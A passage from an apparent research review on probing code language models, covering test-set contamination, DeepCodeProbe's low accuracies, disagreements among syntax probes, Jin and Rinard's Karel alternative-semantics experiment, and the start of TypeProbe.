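| Describing Java code | 18.80 | 17.55 | 14.10 | 13.15 |
| Searching Python code | 79.04 | 78.31 | 75.07 | 73.86 |

With full fine-tuning, which changes every weight in the model, the leaky model was ahead on all four tasks, but only its leads in describing Java code and searching Python code were statistically significant. With prefix tuning, which freezes the model's weights and trains only some added vectors, all four leads were significant. This is probably because full fine-tuning overwrites part of what the model memorized.

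A probe leaves the whole model frozen, so it should overwrite nothing. Hernández López and colleagues came close to this in code search by freezing between one and 11 of the model's 12 layers. The more layers they froze, the larger the leaky model's lead became (correlation 0.76). Each additional frozen layer lowered the leaky model's score by 0.25 points on functions it had trained on and by 0.41 on others, so the gap widened by about 1.6 points from one frozen layer to 11. The clean model showed no such pattern on the same functions, so the ones the leaky model had trained on were not simply easier.

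CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, both in AST-Probe's comparison, showed the leaky pattern too, with rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.80.

### Does the effect reach a syntax probe?

Neither Allamanis nor Hernández López and colleagues trained a probe. The closest evidence comes from the frozen layers, and it concerns code search, which matches functions with descriptions. CodeBERT's training data contained those same pairs but no syntax trees.

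*Contamination Means Overestimation?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between training data that contains only a test's inputs, only its outputs, both but separately, or both as matching pairs. For LLaMA and StarCoder, two large models with public training data, the study compared scores on test samples from that data with scores on altered versions the models had not seen. Matching pairs raised scores by 5.6 to 21.8% in code generation and by 6.5 to 18.4% in describing code. The other three cases had no significant effect, though the comparison may be somewhat insensitive because a model may still recognise a slightly altered function.

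Yang and colleagues also trained small versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2 from scratch on CodeSearchNet, with and without test data mixed in. After full fine-tuning, even matching pairs made no significant difference. This conflicts with the leaky model's lead in describing Java, although both studies used TL-CodeSum for that task. The difference may come from pre-training, because Hernández López and colleagues had trained their model to produce documentation from code, which is almost the same task as the test, whereas Yang and colleagues trained theirs only to predict words. When Yang and colleagues used GPT-2 without any fine-tuning, matching pairs had a large effect.

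Models pretrained on CodeSearchNet have seen a syntax probe's inputs but not its labels, and the results of Yang and colleagues suggest that this inflates scores little, if at all. The risk is greater when the pretraining data also contained the labels. If a probe has to recover the original name of a hidden variable, as in Troshin and Chirkova's suite, a model that memorised the function has seen the answer. GraphCodeBERT has also seen the answers to a data-flow probe, because its training included the data flow of these functions.

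Researchers could also test this directly for syntax. Hernández López and colleagues have published their leaky and clean models, and a parser can generate the labels automatically. Running AST-Probe on both models, using the 29,000 functions that only the leaky one trained on, would show how much having trained on the code raises the F1 score.

### Remedies and what they cost

Splitting by repository puts all functions from one project on the same side of the probe's split. Hugging Face lists each function's repository in CodeSearchNet, so this is easy to do. In one large Java dataset, Allamanis found that splitting this way cut the share of test files with a copy in the training set from 24.1% to 8.9%. The remaining copies are in different projects, so researchers still have to search for duplicates. Functions from one project also resemble each other, so 4,000 test functions from 50 projects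 are less informative than 4,000 from 2,000 projects. Splitting by repository also doesn't prevent the model from having seen the test functions in its training data.

If a model's training data is public, researchers can remove the overlapping functions from the probe's test set. The Stack, a collection of over six terabytes of code that StarCoder's developers drew on, comes with a tool for checking whether it contains a given snippet. But Yang and colleagues chose LLaMA and StarCoder partly because few open models come with their training data. For the others, only the developer can measure the overlap, so it is safest to assume that the training data includes any public GitHub code from before the cutoff. Indirect signs of overlap are hard to interpret. For example, Hernández López and colleagues cite a finding that StarCoder writes better tests for HumanEval, a benchmark available on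 GitHub, than for projects from SourceForge, but this may be because HumanEval's short exercises are easier.

Researchers without access to a model's training data can probe it on code written after the training cutoff. One group collected 76 real Java bugs that postdate the training data of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Such datasets tend to be small and go out of date with the next model, and a comparison of several models has to use code written after the latest of their cutoffs. Allamanis also points out that developers paste old code into new files, so some of the text in a new file may predate the cutoff.

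New code may also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory, such as unfamiliar libraries. A text model can help to correct for this. If G and R are the F1 scores of GraphCodeBERT and RoBERTa, the contribution of the overlap is roughly

(G_old − R_old) − (G_new − R_new),

where "old" means CodeSearchNet and "new" means code written after both models' training, with a separate probe trained on each. For Python, the first bracket is about 0.07. If GraphCodeBERT led by only 0.06 on new code, the overlap would explain about 0.01 of its lead. This assumes that the new code is no harder for one model than for the other, apart from the overlap.

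TypeProbe uses generated programs, which are almost certain to be absent from any model's training data and let the researcher control every name and construct. However, they look less like code people write. A generator that fills in a few templates also produces many programs with the same tree, which again puts copies in both the probe's training and test sets.

AST-Probe widens its sample by testing three languages, but all three come from CodeSearchNet, so none was new to the code models. *GenCodeSearchNet* (Diera, Dahou and colleagues, 2023) goes beyond those languages with 1,070 pieces of commented R code from research projects in psychology and the social sciences. These scripts rarely branch or loop, so a probe for nesting depth would have little to measure.

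Diera and colleagues also compared token frequencies between sets of code, on a scale from 0 (identical frequencies) to 1 (no tokens in common). CodeSearchNet's other five languages are at a distance of 0.55 to 0.61 from its Python training functions, and the R code is at 0.80. Python code with renamed functions and variables is already at 0.54, so the measure reflects vocabulary at least as much as grammar. If a probe did worse on the R scripts, the cause could be the language or the way researchers write analysis code. Adding analysis scripts in Python would help to tell which.

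## DeepCodeProbe and the meaning of low or conflicting scores

A low probe score is hard to interpret, especially without a higher one to compare it with. *DeepCodeProbe* (Majdinasab et al.) reports probe accuracies as low as 8% and concludes that small models can perform their tasks without learning the full syntax of a programming language.

### Small models that receive trees

The four models in the study are much smaller than CodeBERT, and none is a transformer. AST-NN and FuncGNN detect code clones, copies or near-copies of other code. SummarizationTF and CodeSumDRL describe code in English. All four receive program structure as part of their input, so they don't have to infer it from text. FuncGNN takes a control-flow graph, which shows the order in which statements can run, and the others use syntax trees. The probe therefore tests how much of this structure the hidden states retain.

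Majdinasab and colleagues borrowed the names d, c and u from AST-Probe but changed their meanings. d numbers the nodes level by level from the top, c lists each node's children or connections, and u gives each node's label as a number. In the tree for `x = y;`, `assignment_expression` is node 2, and c lists its children as nodes 4, 5 and 6. The table gives the probe's accuracy on each vector as a percentage.

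| Model | Language | d | c | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST-NN | C | 8.65 | 8.63 | 8.65 |
| AST-NN | Java | 8.33 | 8.09 | 8.65 |
| SummarizationTF | Java | 13.83 | 14.79 | 14.79 |
| CodeSumDRL | Python | 41.60 | 33.92 | 28.08 |
| FuncGNN | Java | 43.36 | 98.51 | 39.26 |

Majdinasab and colleagues suggest that the scores are low either because the models are too small to hold the full syntax or because their tasks do not require it. To test the first explanation, they enlarged the layers they probed. Doubling AST-NN's layer size to 256 raised its scores on C to between 13 and 15%, but at 512 the scores fell back below 9%. CodeSumDRL gained about nine points from one doubling and almost nothing from the next. The larger models were also hardly better at their original tasks, so the researchers favour the second explanation.

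Both readings assume that a low score means the syntax is missing, but AST-NN's results cast doubt on this. For that model, d numbers the parts of a program 1, 2, 3 and so on. A fixed list of numbers would match every entry up to the end of the program, yet the probe scored 8%. The three vectors also have very different contents but almost identical scores. A fault common to all three would explain both results. For example, the probe may have failed to train, or the scoring may have required a whole vector to match exactly.

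FuncGNN's 98.51% needs just as much caution. Majdinasab and colleagues conclude that FuncGNN focuses on the connections between statements to detect clones, which is a claim about what the model uses. But its graph convolution layer computes each node's vector from those of the connected nodes, so even an untrained layer would leave traces of the connections in the vectors. Their validation plan included probing untrained models, but the comparison they report uses no probe and instead measures how similar the hidden states of two programs are. In the untrained FuncGNN, clones were already 7.4 points more similar than other pairs, and training widened the gap to 13.6 points. In SummarizationTF, training narrowed the gap from 8.9 points to 5.9.

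### Other explanations for a low score

Before concluding that a model lacks a property, a researcher can test several other explanations.

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong layer | Probe every layer | Another layer scores much higher |
| Wrong token | Probe later tokens or all tokens together | The score rises once the probe sees more context |
| Non-linear encoding | Compare a linear probe with a small MLP, each with a control task | The MLP gains on the real task but not on the control |
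| Too little probe data | Train on a quarter, half and all of the data | The score is still rising at the end |
| Target too demanding | Give the probe an input that plainly contains the answer | The probe fails on that input too |

The last check is the most useful for AST-NN. If the same probe cannot recover d, c and u from a direct encoding of the tree, we cannot conclude anything about the model from the probe's failure on hidden states. The probes may also have targeted the wrong layers, because Majdinasab and colleagues probed AST-NN's recurrent and pooling layers but not the encoding layer that first processes the trees. The pooling layer also compresses the whole program into one fixed-size vector, which makes it hard to recover every node. A non-linear encoding is less likely to be the cause, because the probes had a hidden layer.

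The choice of layer can change a result substantially. Anand and colleagues tested UniXcoder, another code model, on pairs of tokens two steps apart in the tree, and accuracy was 86% at layer 5 but 41% at layer 12. The best layer also depends on the label. *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that syntactic relations between tokens were easiest to predict from shallow layers, while the syntactic role of a single token was easiest to predict from deep ones. A study that probes only the last layer could therefore conclude that a model encodes roles but not relations, even if shallower layers encode the relations.

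The amount of data also varies widely between studies. Anand and colleagues drew the 6,500 token pairs for their distance test from 160 programs, whereas AST-Probe was trained on 20,000 functions per language. A learning curve would show whether more programs would have raised their scores.

### When the easier target is too easy

Majdinasab and colleagues responded to the low scores by simplifying the target. They dropped d, reduced c to whether a node has children, and used the node's plain label for u. AST-NN's accuracy on c rose to 99.17% for C and 97.50% for Java. They took the higher accuracy as evidence that the model had learned an abstraction of the syntax.

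A probe could answer the new question, whether a node has children, with very little help from the model. An `if` statement always has children and a variable name in the source text never does, so a lookup table from node labels to answers would be almost perfect. Even a constant answer might do well. AST-NN splits a program into statement trees, and if most of the nodes it labels are the roots of these trees, "has children" will nearly always be right. The study gives no score for a constant answer, so readers can't tell how far the 99.17% exceeds that baseline. Using an easier target removes one possible explanation for a low score, but it also makes a high score easier to explain without the model.

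CodeSumDRL's probe scored 43.21% on the same question, a stranger result because always giving the more common of two answers is right at least half the time. Either the accuracy does not count single nodes, or the probe did worse than that constant answer. Majdinasab and colleagues suggest that the model lost syntactic information because of its complex input and limited capacity, but a working probe without that information would still do at least as well as the constant answer.

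As DeepCodeProbe notes, the simplified vectors also lack the information needed to rebuild a tree. A better intermediate target would keep some structure, such as which of two nodes is the parent, and come with three baselines: a constant answer, a lookup by label and an untrained model.

### Three accounts of larger models

Majdinasab and colleagues contrast their results with accuracies of over 80% for larger models, citing AST-Probe among others. But AST-Probe's best result on Python was an F1 of 0.755, and F1 on whole trees is not comparable with accuracy on entries of a vector. Studies of the larger models also reached different conclusions. Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022) concluded in *What Do They Capture?* that code models capture syntax well. Ma and colleagues agreed about syntax but found weaker and more variable results for semantics. Anand and colleagues concluded that models miss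 an entire class of syntactic relations.

| Study | Target | Method | Models | Main number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Unlabelled binary tree | Distances between neighbouring tokens, no trained probe | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT | F1 of 51.34 for GraphCodeBERT; 26.36 for a tree that always branches to the right |
| Wan and colleagues | Steps between two tokens in the AST | Linear projection | Same two | Rank correlation of 0.86; 0.60 for the embedding layer |
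| Ma and colleagues | Whether two nodes belong to the same small subtree | Attention pool and MLP | Seven, up to StarCoder and CodeLlama | Correlation between predictions and labels above 0.70 |
| Anand and colleagues | Syntactic relations between tokens | Attention weights, no trained probe | Models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters | 30 to 40% of relations found |

Attention weights determine how much each token draws on every other token when a layer computes that token's new hidden state. Each transformer layer has several heads, each with its own set of weights. Wan and colleagues first measured how many of the token pairs with a weight above 0.3 share a parent in the AST. In the best of CodeBERT's 144 heads, 67.25% did. They then built trees by splitting the code wherever neighbouring tokens differed most, either in their attention weights or in their hidden states, and found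 that attention weights produced better trees.

Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado, who developed AST-Probe with two colleagues, raised two objections to these trees. The first is that the score compares trees of different kinds and has a random component. Wan and colleagues reduce each inner node to a pair of leaves, choosing at random when a leaf has several candidates. The node above `x = y` could become (`x`, `=`) in one tree and (`x`, `y`) in the other, so identical nodes may not match. This makes 51.34 hard to interpret by itself, although the right-branching baseline is subject to the same randomness and scored about half as much. GraphCodeBERT's lead is somewhat inflated because its score is the best across many combinations of layer, head and distance measure, while the baseline's score involved no such selection.

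The other objection is that measuring distances across all 768 dimensions of a hidden state mixes syntax with everything else the state encodes. AST-Probe suggests this is why attention did better. That is plausible, but it applies only to the trees built from hidden states. In their separate test of distances, Wan and colleagues trained a projection, and the correlation rose from 0.60 on the embedding layer to 0.86 on GraphCodeBERT's fifth layer.

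### Is an edge count a measure of syntax?

Ma and colleagues reject distances altogether, arguing that the number of edges between two tokens need not reflect how closely the syntax relates them. In one of their examples, an `if` condition contains the variables `a` and `b`, and a later `return` statement uses `a` again. The first `a` is two edges from `b` in the tree and four from the second `a`. In CodeBERT's hidden states, however, the first `a` is farther from `b` (85.45) than from the second `a` (65.78).

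This example does not refute a trained distance probe, since the two occurrences of `a` are close because they are the same word, and a projection can drop the directions that identify words. It does support AST-Probe's objection to using all dimensions. Another of their examples is more damaging. A function's parameter `b` is four edges from the next parameter, `c`, and also four edges from the word `return` at the end of the function, though most programmers would say the two parameters belong together. Edge counts taken together can still describe a tree, but a single count is a poor measure of syntactic closeness.

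Ma and colleagues therefore ask whether two nodes belong to the same small subtree, such as the one containing `int`, `a` and `=`. The four smaller models scored best between layers 2 and 4. For semantics, the same kind of probe predicts whether one statement can run directly after another, controls whether the other runs, or supplies data to it. Scores were lower on these semantic tasks, and lowest for execution order. This may mean that the models represent semantics less well, but the task may also be harder for the probe, because the statements are longer and further apart than the tokens in a small subtree. The high syntax scores also need a control task because the probe is an MLP.

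### What comes from the instrument and what from the models

GraphCodeBERT appears in all three studies with the same weights, so any disagreement about it must come from the measurements or from the code the studies used. The conflict over attention comes from the measurements. Wan and colleagues measured precision, the share of strong attention weights that match a syntactic relation, while Anand and colleagues measured recall, the share of relations matched by a strong weight. If a program has 1,000 related pairs and a head gives 100 pairs a high weight, 67 of them related, then precision is 67% and recall is 6.7%, and both figures are correct.

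Anand and colleagues showed that a threshold of 0.3 keeps only 0.14% of CodeBERT's attention weights. They lowered it to 0.05, which gave the best balance of precision and recall. They also argued that high precision often comes from heads that simply attend to the next token, which is usually syntactically related. That cannot explain the 67.25% in Wan and colleagues' study, which did not count neighbouring tokens as related.

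Their own estimate of 30 to 40% has a different weakness, since it comes from only the best head in each layer. The twelve heads in a layer could each cover different relations, so combining them would show how many relations the whole layer misses.

The claim that models fail to relate keywords to identifiers also depends on the probing method, and it is based mainly on attention. When Anand and colleagues applied DirectProbe, a clustering method, to GraphCodeBERT's hidden states, the method correctly classified 86% of the identifiers that share a parent with a given keyword and 75% of those that do not. For tokens of any kind, the figures were 87% and 76%. At least for this relation, identifiers were only slightly harder to classify than tokens in general. The evidence for a gap in the hidden states comes from the distance test, where accuracy was lower on identifiers.

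Anand and colleagues also report that larger models encode less syntax than smaller ones. Averaged over the five tree distances, with tokens of any kind, last-layer accuracy is 71% for GraphCodeBERT and 56% for CodeT5+ 2B. On a middle layer of each model, accuracy is 76% and 66%, so using a middle layer shrinks the gap by a third. The result is also weak evidence about models with billions of parameters, because the encoder of CodeT5+ 2B, the part that reads the code, follows the design of a 350-million-parameter model.

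The test is partly unfair to CodeGen, the largest model in the study. CodeGen processes tokens from left to right, so its hidden states for `if` and `var1` are the same in `if var1:` and `if var1 == var2:`, although the distances differ. GraphCodeBERT's hidden states depend on the whole line. Probing the colon as well would make the test fair to CodeGen.

Model size explains little of the disagreement. The fairest test compares two versions of CodeT5+ with the same architecture. Last-layer accuracy is 65.2% with 220 million parameters and 64.6% with 770 million, a difference too small to be meaningful on 1,300 test pairs. Ma and colleagues also found that large language models had no great advantage over the smaller ones.

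Training does seem to matter. A version of the 220-million-parameter model suited to summarisation and retrieval scored only 53.2%, 12 points below the standard version. The method, layer and test pairs were the same, so this difference comes from the models. The additional training may still have moved syntactic information to earlier layers, which could be checked by comparing the two models layer by layer.

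## The Karel experiment: giving the probe different semantics

A syntax tree describes how a program is written, but not what happens when it runs. To find out whether a code model also represents what happens at runtime, researchers can probe for the program's state after each step, such as a robot's position or a variable's value. However, the program's text and inputs determine its state, so the model might store only a record of the text, and the probe might learn to execute it. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested this explanation by changing what a programming language's instructions mean and checking whether a new probe could learn the changed meaning as well as the original one.

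### A robot whose intermediate states stay hidden

Karel is a teaching language from the 1970s in which programs steer a robot around a grid. Jin and Rinard used five of its instructions. `move` moves the robot forward one space unless an obstacle blocks the way, `turnLeft` and `turnRight` rotate it by 90 degrees, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker where it stands. They left out loops and conditions, so every instruction runs once and produces one new state.

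Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions and ran each on five random grids. The training text for each program consists of the five input grids with their output grids, followed by the program itself. It does not include the intermediate grids produced between instructions. They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch on this text. They then gave the model the grids for 10,000 new tasks, and for 92.4% of the tasks it wrote a program that turned all five inputs into the right outputs.

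While the model wrote its programs, Jin and Rinard recorded the hidden state from which it chose each instruction, averaged over all layers. They then executed the instruction in a simulator to get the label, which consists of the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faces an obstacle. The probe's score is the geometric mean of its accuracies on these three parts, as a percentage. Jin and Rinard use "current state" to mean the state *after* the instruction the model is about to write, so the probe also needs some information about that instruction.

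| Predictor | Current state | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Baseline that knows the current state | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

The score for the current state rises by 19 points from the linear probe to the largest MLP. The model may encode the state non-linearly, or the larger probes may be executing part of the program themselves. Scores for the separate features make the second possibility hard to dismiss. After the first instruction, the linear probe gets the direction right 46.7% of the time and the two-layer MLP 89.1%. For position, the gain is much smaller, from 85.0% to 93.3%.

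A linear probe could not compute the robot's direction from a record of the text. Suppose a hidden state contained only the robot's starting direction and the turn it makes. A left turn from north and a right turn from south both leave the robot facing west, while the other two combinations leave it facing east. A linear probe cannot get all four cases right, for the same reason that Troshin and Chirkova's linear probe could not check whether two tokens match. An MLP probe can learn the rule from its training labels.

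In the second half of training, the probes' scores rose along with the share of correct programs (R² between 0.82 and 0.90). This is evidence that training made the state easier to extract, but a model that learned to record the text more clearly would produce the same trend. Two quantities that rise during a single training run will also correlate whether or not one depends on the other.

### Predicting states the program has not reached

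Jin and Rinard also take the scores for future states as a sign that the model encodes what it "intends" to write. The baseline in the table, which always predicts that the state will not change, beats every probe one step ahead. Two steps ahead, only the two-layer MLP beats the baseline, by 1.7 points.

But the baseline uses the true current state, which the probes have to infer. A probe that inferred the current state as accurately as the two-layer MLP and always predicted no change would score roughly 0.823 × 0.839 = 69% one step ahead, plus a few predictions that were correct by chance. The MLP scored 79.2%, so the language model's hidden states seem to contain some information about later steps.

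The probe could be predicting the next state from the output grids rather than from a plan. The prompt contains these grids, which show where the robot must end up and which way it must face. Near the end of a program, this information could be enough to predict the next state without any trace of the coming instructions.

The same doubt applies to the first version of the study, *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023), which probed only for direction. When the probe had the current direction right, it predicted the direction two steps ahead with 61.0% accuracy, compared with 40.7% for the best guess from the current direction alone. But the training programs averaged only 2.5 instructions, so a state two steps ahead would often have been the final one.

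### Redefining the instructions

Random labels cannot test whether the probe executes the program. As Jin and Rinard point out, a control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense would give each program state random features, and no probe could work those out by interpreting a record of the instructions. A suitable control needs labels that follow from the program text by rules as regular as the original ones, but that the model had no reason to learn. Jin and Rinard obtained such labels in four steps:

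1. They assigned new meanings to the instructions, drawn from the meanings that already exist in the language.
2. They ran the model's programs again under the new meanings, from the same input grids, and recorded the new states.
3. They trained a new probe to predict the new states from the *original* hidden states.
4. They compared its score with that of the original probe.

The experiment used two alternative semantics. The "flip" semantics only swaps left and right turns, while the "adversarial" semantics changes all five instructions.

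| Instruction | Flip meaning | Adversarial meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `pickMarker` | pick up a marker | turn right |
| `putMarker` | put down a marker | turn left |
| `turnRight` | turn left | move |
| `turnLeft` | turn right | turn right |
| `move` | move | turn left |

Take the program `turnRight`, `move`, `turnLeft`, and a robot that starts facing north with no obstacles nearby.

| After | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
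|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | at start, facing east | at start, facing west | 1 north, facing north |
| `move` | 1 east, facing east | 1 west, facing west | 1 north, facing west |
| `turnLeft` | 1 east, facing north | 1 west, facing north | 1 north, facing north |

The model's hidden states are the same in all three columns, and only the probe's labels change. If the hidden states store only a list of instructions, the probe has to execute them itself, and it could learn to do this for any of the columns. If the hidden states contain "1 east, facing east", the original probe can read this directly, while the other probes have to convert it to their own labels.

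Probes on the alternative meanings did worse in every case.

| Probe for the current state | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Jin and Rinard conclude that the probe's own learning cannot explain the whole score. They argue that if the hidden states contained only a record of inputs and instructions, probes would learn all the meanings about equally well. The probes learned the original meaning better, so Jin and Rinard infer that the hidden states contain something more, which they take to be the program's state under that meaning.

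### Are the alternative meanings equally hard to compute?

The flip semantics is well matched to the original. If left and right turns are equally common, every flipped path is as long and winding as the path it mirrors, except where obstacles interfere. Early in training, when the model still wrote repetitive programs, original and flipped labels gave nearly the same scores. Jin and Rinard rightly count this in favour of their control. At one point the model answered every task with nine `pickMarker` instructions. Because the robot never moved, a probe could score well under either semantics.

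The adversarial semantics is a poorer match for the original. Two of the five instructions turn the robot in the original language, but four do under the adversarial meanings. If the instructions are equally common, a probe that executes a stored program must therefore track twice as many turns, and each mistake about direction also misplaces later moves. Such a probe would score lower on the adversarial labels even if the hidden states contained only text. Jin and Rinard found that the adversarial gap fluctuated early in training and was often negative, and they suggest that some sets of programs are easier under one meaning than under the other.

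Their two conditions for a proper control do not prevent this. They require that the new meanings come from the existing language and that the programs keep their syntactic structure, but not that each meaning occur as often as before. Adding that condition would still leave plenty of controls. Five meanings can be assigned to five instructions in 120 ways, which give 60 distinct sets of labels because neither marker instruction affects the robot's direction or position. If the assignments are otherwise equally hard, the original would have a 1 in 60 (1.7%) chance of scoring highest by luck.

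A more direct check would be to train the same probe on the program text and input grids, without the model. If that probe also did 6 to 12 points worse on the adversarial labels, task difficulty would be enough to explain the gap. The 2024 paper doesn't include this comparison.

### Does a gap show that the model represents the state?

Even if the original and flipped meanings were equally difficult, the probe could do better on the original labels because of the output grids in the prompt. Jin and Rinard produced these grids by running programs under the original meanings, so at the last instruction of a correct program, the original label matches the output grid and the flipped label usually does not. A hidden state that recorded the whole prompt would let the probe predict the original labels better, even if the model tracked no intermediate states.

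In a related experiment in the paper's appendix, Jin and Rinard replaced every output with an empty grid and fed the model the randomly generated programs instead of letting it write its own. The next table uses the state after the last instruction already in the text, because the model cannot predict random instructions. Gaps are in points below the original score.

| Probe | Original score: outputs shown | Outputs hidden | Flip gap: shown | Hidden | Adversarial gap: shown | Hidden |
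|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 64.4 | 60.5 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| MLP, one layer | 83.6 | 79.8 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 10.1 | 15.1 |
| MLP, two layers | 85.6 | 82.5 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

Without the outputs, the probes still recovered the state nearly as well as before, but they recovered the flipped state almost equally well, so the advantage over the better-matched control almost disappeared. The remaining advantage was mainly over the adversarial semantics, where difficulty could also explain the gap.

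Jin and Rinard reply that the flip semantics is a very strong baseline because reflecting the original state often gives the flipped one. In an open grid, the true state and whether the robot started on a north–south or an east–west line are enough to determine the flipped state exactly. An MLP could learn this reflection, so we would expect a gap near zero whether the model merely records the text or actually represents the state. A gap can be evidence against the record hypothesis, but the lack of one does not confirm that hypothesis.

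The linear probe is more informative here because the direction of the reflection depends on the starting line, and a linear probe has trouble combining the two. Its gap is small, at 0.7 points, but the gap grew during training as the model wrote more correct programs. For direction alone, the gap reached 3.1 points after five instructions. These results are some evidence that the model tracks the state without help from the outputs, though they come from one training run. The empty grids are unlike anything in the training text, so the model may track states better under normal conditions than this test suggests. Scoring the ordinary programs by distance from their last instruction would help, because the output grids should matter most near the end.

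The model might also recall states instead of computing them. For example, it might have seen a training program whose output was the same grid that `turnRight`, `move` produces. Jin and Rinard designed the dataset to exclude this, since every training program has at least six instructions. After five instructions, the one-layer MLP still identified the direction 79.7% of the time and the position 74.9%. The exclusion is incomplete because a six-instruction program can end in the same state as a two-instruction one if its last four turns cancel out. But position accuracy fell steadily from 92.9% after one instruction to 62.2% after eight. Errors that build up during execution would produce this decline, while recall of stored outputs would not obviously do so.

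There is therefore good evidence that the state is decodable and that training made it easier to decode. The evidence that the model computes the state step by step is weaker. It is an open question whether the model uses the state to choose its instructions, as Rinard told MIT News.

### Latent causal probing

Jin (2024), in *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language*, his doctoral thesis, places the problem in a wider framework that he calls latent causal probing. It uses a structural causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which others, and includes both the process that generated the training text and the probing experiment. For Karel, the unseen intermediate states can affect a probe's score along two routes:

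```
states → training text → model → hidden states → probe's score
states → probe's labels → trained probe → probe's score
```

Information about program states can reach the probe through the model, if the model picked up traces of the states from its training text, or through the labels used to train the probe. The first route is the one of interest. Redefining the instructions for the probe changes the second route and leaves the model as it was. Latent causal probing instead intervenes on the process that generates the data, to trace the influence of the hidden variables through the model's representations. Jin concludes from his experiments that language models can learn such variables from text alone.

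Changing the training data can also get around unequal difficulty. Suppose we train model A on Karel text with the original meanings and model B on text with the adversarial meanings, then probe both models for both kinds of state. The scores here are invented.

| Model | Original labels | Adversarial labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trained on original meanings | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| B, trained on adversarial meanings | 75 | 73 | 2 |

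If the difference arose only because the adversarial labels were harder, it would be about 12 points for both models. It is only 2 for the second model, so 10 points depend on which semantics the model learned from. Researchers would still have to hide the output grids when probing, because each model's outputs follow from its own semantics. The design also requires a second training run, which took about eight days on one graphics processor in the original study.

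### From Karel to ordinary code

Karel without loops and conditions is a favourable case for this method. Every program runs to its end under any assignment of meanings, so there is always a label. That is no longer true of a simple Python loop:

```
i = 0
while i < 3:
    i = i + 1
```

If `+` and `-` exchange meanings, a loop that should count `i` up from zero to a limit counts down instead and never ends. Other swaps make programs crash, for instance by dividing by zero. Researchers could restrict themselves to programs that work under both meanings, but those programs might not be typical.

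Names can also confound the alternative-semantics control. Jin and Rinard's model started from random weights, so `turnRight` was an arbitrary symbol to it at first. Public code, however, contains many functions called `increase` that increase something. If the hidden states of a model trained on such code reflect the name, a probe can predict the original result better than the swapped one, producing a gap even if the model doesn't track execution. The control would then have to use programs with neutral names.

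In ordinary code, the prompt may contain the value the probe is meant to decode. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, report that on executed Python their probe could not separate the computed state from what the prompt already shows. Their main experiments test whether a model remembers which task belongs to which name. There, they compare the probe's accuracy with that of guessing among the candidates in the prompt. With six candidates, this baseline is 16.7%, compared with 4% for guessing among all 25 possible answers.

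Real code also doesn't always have a single correct state for the model to represent. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) gives the examples of a branch that depends on a random number or on an outside service. If the model's input doesn't show which branch the program took, the model can at best represent a distribution over possible states, and a probe trained on the state that occurred would score this as partly wrong. The opposite result is also possible, since a model could represent straight-line execution well but fail at loops. The Karel study can't establish which is more likely.

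Later studies have reused parts of the design more often than the probing control itself. *Future Token Prediction* (2024) trained two architectures on the Karel task and compared how many correct programs they wrote. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) comes closer to Jin and Rinard's idea. Its benchmark leaves the programs unchanged, puts altered rules for the language in the prompt, and tests whether a model's answers follow them. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) reuses these altered rules and has models predict whether a program in a small C-like language will execute. Both studies test answers, not hidden states. If models fall back on the usual meanings, as the title of the 2025 paper has it, their hidden states may well be aligned with those meanings too, but a model could also give the usual answer because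 it has seen similar programs, without tracking any states.

Silva and colleagues cite the Karel study as a precedent for probing the current and future programs of coding agents. They predicted test outcomes better than chance up to about 25 steps before an agent reached them. Their shuffled labels cannot rule out that the probe infers the outcome from a record of the agent's actions. An alternative semantics is hardly feasible for a whole repository, because almost every test would fail. The baseline from the Karel study would be easier to reuse. Across all their runs, the median was 52 steps but only two edits, and a label stays the same until the next edit. Predicting that the current test result will not change might therefore also work well 25 steps ahead.

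## TypeProbe: renamed variables and a second programming language

Jin and Rinard kept the programs the same and changed what their instructions meant. Gorgone and Carcassi, who studied types, instead kept what a program does and changed its surface. They randomised the names, wrote the program in a second language, or gave variables names that contradict their types. A probe that still finds the types can't depend entirely on the surface features that changed. They probed two left-to-right code models, SantaCoder with 1.1 billion parameters and CodeLlama with 7 billion.

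### One program, three tasks

The dataset has three parts of 90,000 generated programs each: Java, Python with type annotations and Python without them. All three contain the same underlying programs, but each part has its own random names and values. The published example in unannotated Python looks like this, with □ for a gap that the model has to fill:

```
def f_a(x):
    return x + 1

def f_b(xs):
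    return len(xs)

n = 30328
y = f_□(n)
```

Only `f_a` fits, because `n` is a whole number and `len` only accepts values that have a length. One linear probe predicts which function belongs in the gap, here `f_a`. A second predicts the type of the argument `n`, and a third predicts the type of the result `y`. Both types are `int` in this example. The eight possible types are text, truth values, whole numbers, decimals and lists of each. Random guessing is right half the time for the function and 12.5% of the time for each type.

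Both models learned to fill gaps in code. The prompt gives the code before the gap, the code after it, and then a marker, where the model starts writing the missing piece. Gorgone and Carcassi read the hidden state of this marker. Because the marker comes last, even a left-to-right model has processed the whole program by that point, unlike when Anand and colleagues tested CodeGen.

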